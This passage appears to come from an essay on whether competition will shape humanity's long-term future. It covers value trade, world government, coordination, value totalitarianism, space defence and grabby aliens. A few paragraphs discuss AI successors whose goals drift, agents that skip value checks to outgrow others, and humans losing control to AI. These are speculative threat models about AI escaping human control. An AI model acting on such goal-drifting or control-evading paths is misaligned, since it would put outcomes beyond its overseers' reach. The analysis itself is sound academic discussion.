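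People who disagree about values may be able to trade. Someone who loves untouched nature might keep the Earth and the nearby stars, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible takes the distant galaxies. Each would get most of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with trade is more plausible than everyone coming to share one view. But they worry about threats. If one group offers not to create suffering in return for more galaxies, the others may end up worse off than if they'd had no one to trade with.

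A single person can also be uncertain between views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three. If extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1, a common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001 on the first view, because value keeps growing with scale, and 0.8 on the other two. The average is about 0.53, so she should slightly prefer a 54 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that reckless. The calculation also assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show that other ways of comparing the views can lead to different choices.

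Better evidence would help with some of these disagreements. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. If some of our successors kept friendship and art while others gave them up, and people could move freely between the two ways of life, we could learn something from where they chose to stay. This evidence would be imperfect, because moving might change what they wanted, but it would be better than the contentment of people who have never had a friend.

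## Can competition be restrained, and at what cost?

Someone who expects competition to lead to a poor future may still have to accept it if trying to prevent it would probably lead to a worse one. Suppose a wisely governed future scores 100, an unrestrained competitive one 30, and a permanent world tyranny minus 20. If restraining competition led to wise government when it succeeded and tyranny when it failed, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above about 42 per cent. Other scores would give a different threshold, but we always have to compare a competitive future with the futures we could reach, as well as with the ideal one.

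### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not necessarily bad. A chosen future can contain plenty of competition, as long as people set up that competition for a purpose, as they do with elections. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen if the most powerful parties would have agreed to it at the start.

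Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. The writer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no way to agree worldwide to keep foraging. In *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, an interview with the podcaster David Wright, Hanson says much the same about all of history, which he compares to a fast train that humanity has never driven.

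Competition may look weaker today than it will in the long run. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He suggests that such practices last because technology keeps changing which practices are advantageous, so selection doesn't have time to eliminate them. If technology eventually stops improving, the practices that win could last indefinitely. Competition could also change what people want, so that even if their descendants got a chance to choose the future, they would choose with values that competition had shaped.

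### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi argues that humanity can avoid an evolutionary future only with a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that help people compete but have bad results. States might create one voluntarily by giving international bodies more power. The International Atomic Energy Agency already helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons. If such bodies could impose their decisions by force, they would amount to a world government. A new religion or ideology might also unite the world. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and not foreseen the rise of Islam.

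A world government might also arise through conquest. Assadi says the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. A country that started at 15 per cent and pulled ahead in a similar way might reach 95 per cent and overpower everyone else. A country might also conquer the world if it alone could block nuclear missiles. But several countries might make the same advances at once, and then none of them could dominate. Any world government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

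Coordination doesn't always need a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones, and the fishers policed the system themselves. On a larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

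Rivals find it harder to restrain competition when they can't trust one another. Suppose two states agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 and avoid the war. But the stronger state might then use its new land to demand more. Assadi discusses deposits that a state would lose if it broke its word, and "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. But one side might hide a flaw in the robot. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly accept fake warheads as real. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material in it.

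People with a strong enough defence can ignore their competitors. The Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. A group might also compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe and then live as it wanted, which is essentially Carl Shulman's plan for settling the universe.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

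P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

Someone who puts each of the three probabilities at 50 per cent should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5 per cent chance. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident that each safeguard would work even if the earlier ones had failed. This condition matters because the distrust that prevented a world government would probably make treaties harder too. Anyone who thinks humans may first die out or lose control to AI should reduce the figure accordingly.

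The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the safeguards, which may be too strong. If Beren Millidge is right that competition tends to produce cooperative values, competition alone might lead to a world that people would have chosen. On the other hand, a safeguard only makes choice possible. A world government, for example, might do nothing about competition. Assadi doesn't defend any particular probability, but he concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake. This seems right even if the formula is only a rough guide.

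### Why the pressure may never stop

Advanced AI might make it easier to keep values fixed. Assadi points out that AIs needn't age or die, that they could correct errors in their stored goals, and that people could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. Many people who think about AI expect something like this to permanently "decouple" values from competition, so that an agent's values would no longer affect how well it competed.

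A contributor to an online forum gives more than a 30 per cent probability that decoupling will never happen. It requires agents that can redesign themselves, or build cleverer successors, without changing what they want. Checking for this takes time and rules out promising designs that nobody fully understands. An agent that wants its successors to be powerful, whatever they value, can skip the checks and grow faster. The contributor compares such agents to countries whose colonies broke away. Britain, for example, lost its American colonies, but they spread its language and much of its law across a continent.

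Complete recklessness wouldn't win either, because an agent whose successors don't resemble it leaves nothing of itself behind. Competition would therefore favour intermediate stability, and values would keep changing. The contributor suspects that the pressure would be strongest at frontiers, with unclaimed resources or entirely new designs for minds.

If this is right, we can't rely on AIs to compete on our behalf and later give us what they gain. They would have to keep the same goal through as much change as the Earth has seen in its whole history. But a paperclip maximiser would also struggle to keep its goal, so the future is less likely to be worthless. The contributor guesses that a future under such AIs would be about a tenth as good as one that humans controlled, and that we could improve it by starting with AIs whose own flourishing we would value. People could also use more limited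 AIs to delay the handover while they worked out how to build good successors.

The strength of this argument depends on how much time and resources the checks would take. Shulman's probes need only carry a fixed set of instructions, which takes few resources. Proving that a new kind of mind shares your values could be far harder. But if minds eventually reach the limits of technology, there will be no new designs to check, and those who skip the checks will lose their advantage. In that case, decoupling might come only after values have changed a great deal.

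### What restraint would involve

Bostrom considers two ways to protect agents that care about more than growth. One is to prevent their rivals from arising. But even perfectly copied minds would change as they learned, grew up and acquired new abilities, and preventing every dangerous change might require a static society with no experiments. In addition, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up all leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

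Bostrom prefers to change which kinds of minds succeed. A singleton could tax minds that hire out most of their thinking and subsidise those that remain whole. Unlike a ban, a tax would still allow outsourcing where it was most useful. He thinks music lovers who tried to protect music with their own money would face a free-rider problem. A million people may all want musicians to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution would make almost no difference. Each therefore spends the money on something else, and the musicians disappear.

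Carlsmith lists harsher possible measures, including a ban on creating power maximisers and limits on reproduction, settling space, technological progress and building up weapons. Enforcers would also have to watch for gradual change, since a company might come to value growth for its own sake without anyone intending it.

A world government would also have to guard against competition within itself. Its officials would still compete for promotion and its departments for money, so those that cared most about expanding might gradually take over. Bostrom suggests that people who alter their own minds could make "safety pacts". Before the change, a woman would give someone she trusted, perhaps a copy of herself, the power to reverse it if her earlier self wouldn't have approved. A government could similarly give an independent body the power to undo its reforms. But that body would have to keep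 its own values from drifting while still learning enough to understand the reforms.

### The price of control

Hanson thinks restraining competition could become what he calls "value totalitarianism". Political totalitarians, he says in the reply reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, control social institutions in detail to prevent political change they don't want. Value totalitarians would control everything that affects values in the same way, and would give up growth until they were sure of success. Either every team building AI would have to accept the approved values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. Hanson compares this to brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they were taught, but he concedes that we should consider it among our options.

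This is a serious charge against anyone who wants to specify our successors' values in detail. It has less force against a ban on power maximisers alone, which could leave everyone else free to hold different values, just as a law against murder leaves people free to disagree about religion. A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed roughly this, and Carlsmith agreed that it would help if only a narrow range of values turned out to be dangerous. However, the police can usually recognise a murder from what someone has done, whereas finding a power maximiser before it became powerful might mean inspecting people's minds.

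Carlsmith compares rulers who restrain their successors to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children after hearing that they would overthrow him. Such restraint may also fail, as it did for Cronus when his son Zeus escaped and overthrew him. Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening, but he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint, at least on power maximisers.

A world tyranny could last much longer than earlier ones. Assadi quotes a warning from Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised Hanson's picture of the ems. Caplan argues that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no neighbours to show its rulers that life could be better. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make it safer, since "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. Many East Germans saw what they were missing by watching West German television, but the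 citizens of a world state would have no other country to compare with their own.

Even a well-meaning government could make a mistake permanent, as the ancient Greeks would have done if they had fixed their values forever. Hanson adds that organisations without competitors may deteriorate as old legal systems and large computer programs seem to, with each change making them harder to repair.

Bostrom replies that a singleton need not be a tyranny, or even a state. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that nearly everyone shares and enforces. It might interfere very little in most people's lives, and it could allow experiments because it could step in if they went wrong.

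This shows that a good singleton is possible, but we might not get one. Carlsmith points out that people who call for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it. The power to stop an experiment that goes wrong could also be used to stop an opposition party. Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote coordination than world government, presumably because an agreement among several powers leaves each able to resist the others. He also notes that one of the main reasons to fear an evolutionary future is the belief that leaders have little control over history, and people who believe that should doubt that leaders can prevent such a future through any of these plans.

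### Attack and defence in space

Hanson told Wright that a central government could limit competition on a planet, or even across a solar system, but would find this much harder once colonists left for other stars. People who feared what those colonists might become would therefore have reason to forbid them to leave.

Bostrom's less drastic solution is to give every colonist a basic desire to obey a few laws, including a law to pass on the same desire. Nobody would leave until engineers could do this reliably. But this works only if values can survive repeated redesign, and they can't if the argument against decoupling is right.

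If defenders have the advantage, people who want to keep their values may not need an interstellar government. Distance is their main protection. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who warns that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, about four hours to reach Neptune, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. Deudney therefore thinks such weapons could not strike quickly at greater distances. The paper adds that the delay might not matter much if the beam still destroyed its target.

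Capturing a distant settlement is harder than damaging it, because invaders need fuel to brake and a projectile meant only to hit something doesn't. An essay excerpted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that invaders reaching another galaxy can't count on anyone there to help them slow down. They have to bring the fuel, and whoever launches them has to accelerate that fuel too. Suppose a ship needs nine tonnes of braking fuel for each tonne that arrives. At speeds well below that of light, a ship with the same engine travelling twice as fast would need 99 tonnes.

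The first settlers also have to slow down, but nobody is waiting to shoot at them when they arrive. This supports the view that whoever arrives first can keep what they find. It doesn't show that they would be safe, since an enemy who couldn't take their galaxy might still wreck it, or threaten to. Defence also protects only against outsiders. A secure galaxy could still have fierce competition inside it, and if its rulers tortured their subjects, no outsider could rescue them.

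Some dangers might make a strong government necessary even if invasion were impossible. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself) and vacuum decay (a collapse of the present state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light). JordanStone argues that with many independent settlements, someone will almost inevitably set off such a disaster unless an extremely effective government reaches all of them.

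Suppose such disasters are possible, and each of a million settled star systems has a one in a billion chance per year of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63 per cent over 1,000 years, and one is almost certain over 10,000. One reader of the argument is more hopeful, because people who foresaw the danger could send AI monitors with every group of settlers. That might work, but it would bring back the controls that distance seemed to make unnecessary.

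### Rivals from elsewhere

Restraint on Earth could also put us at a disadvantage against civilisations that began elsewhere. Hanson argues that we will eventually meet some of them, based on a model of ever-expanding "grabby" aliens that he published with three colleagues in 2021.

In the model, a planet produces a civilisation only after several very unlikely steps, which might include the origin of life. If there are six such steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is about a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so we might expect most civilisations to arise long after ours. Hanson and his colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. We can't see them yet because they spread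 so fast that they arrive not long after the first light that would reveal them.

We would lose very little by taking a long pause to think before spreading, but a lot by permanently spreading more slowly. Suppose the nearest rivals start a billion light years away in every direction, everyone spreads at half the speed of light, and we ignore the expansion of the universe. If we waited a million years longer than our rivals, our territory would reach only 0.05 per cent less far. If restraint permanently slowed us to 40 per cent of the speed of light, our territory would reach 11 per cent less far and contain about 30 per cent less space. We would at least keep that territory if defenders had the advantage, but we might lose it too if attackers did.

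A civilisation that never expanded might feel it had to stop others from expanding. Hanson offered Wright an openly speculative story along these lines to explain reports of UFOs. In it, aliens related to us have banned their own people from founding colonies, and have come here to impress us into following the same rule. He gives this story about a 1 in 1,000 chance before considering the evidence from sightings.

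Carlsmith agrees that if we restrained ourselves and then met fully grown power maximisers, we would lose or end up in a wasteful arms race. But he doubts that we will meet any. He thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely big, and he trusts this simple reasoning more than Hanson's elaborate model, though he admits he could be wrong. If he is right, the only competitors we have to restrain will come from Earth, and we may be able to restrain them before they leave.

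### How much restraint?

The table compares three degrees of competition. Where competition is unlimited, "control" means the control that each separate community has over itself.

| Competition | With good control | With bad control |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Communities keep what they value if they can defend it cheaply, and otherwise give it up or fall behind | Selection decides, and the result could be anything from a varied world, like nature, to one with no conscious beings |
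| Limited by a few rules | People experiment freely, and nobody may create power maximisers or start ruinous races | Rulers use the rules against their opponents, but surviving rivals may still expose or replace them |
| Almost none | Much of what people now value survives, but they rarely discover anything better | Tyranny, stagnation or a moral mistake lasts for a very long time |

Limited competition looks best if people control it well, but the limits may be hard to keep where they are. An agency that could find every power maximiser could probably enforce almost any other rule, while a weaker agency might miss one that went on to outgrow everyone else.
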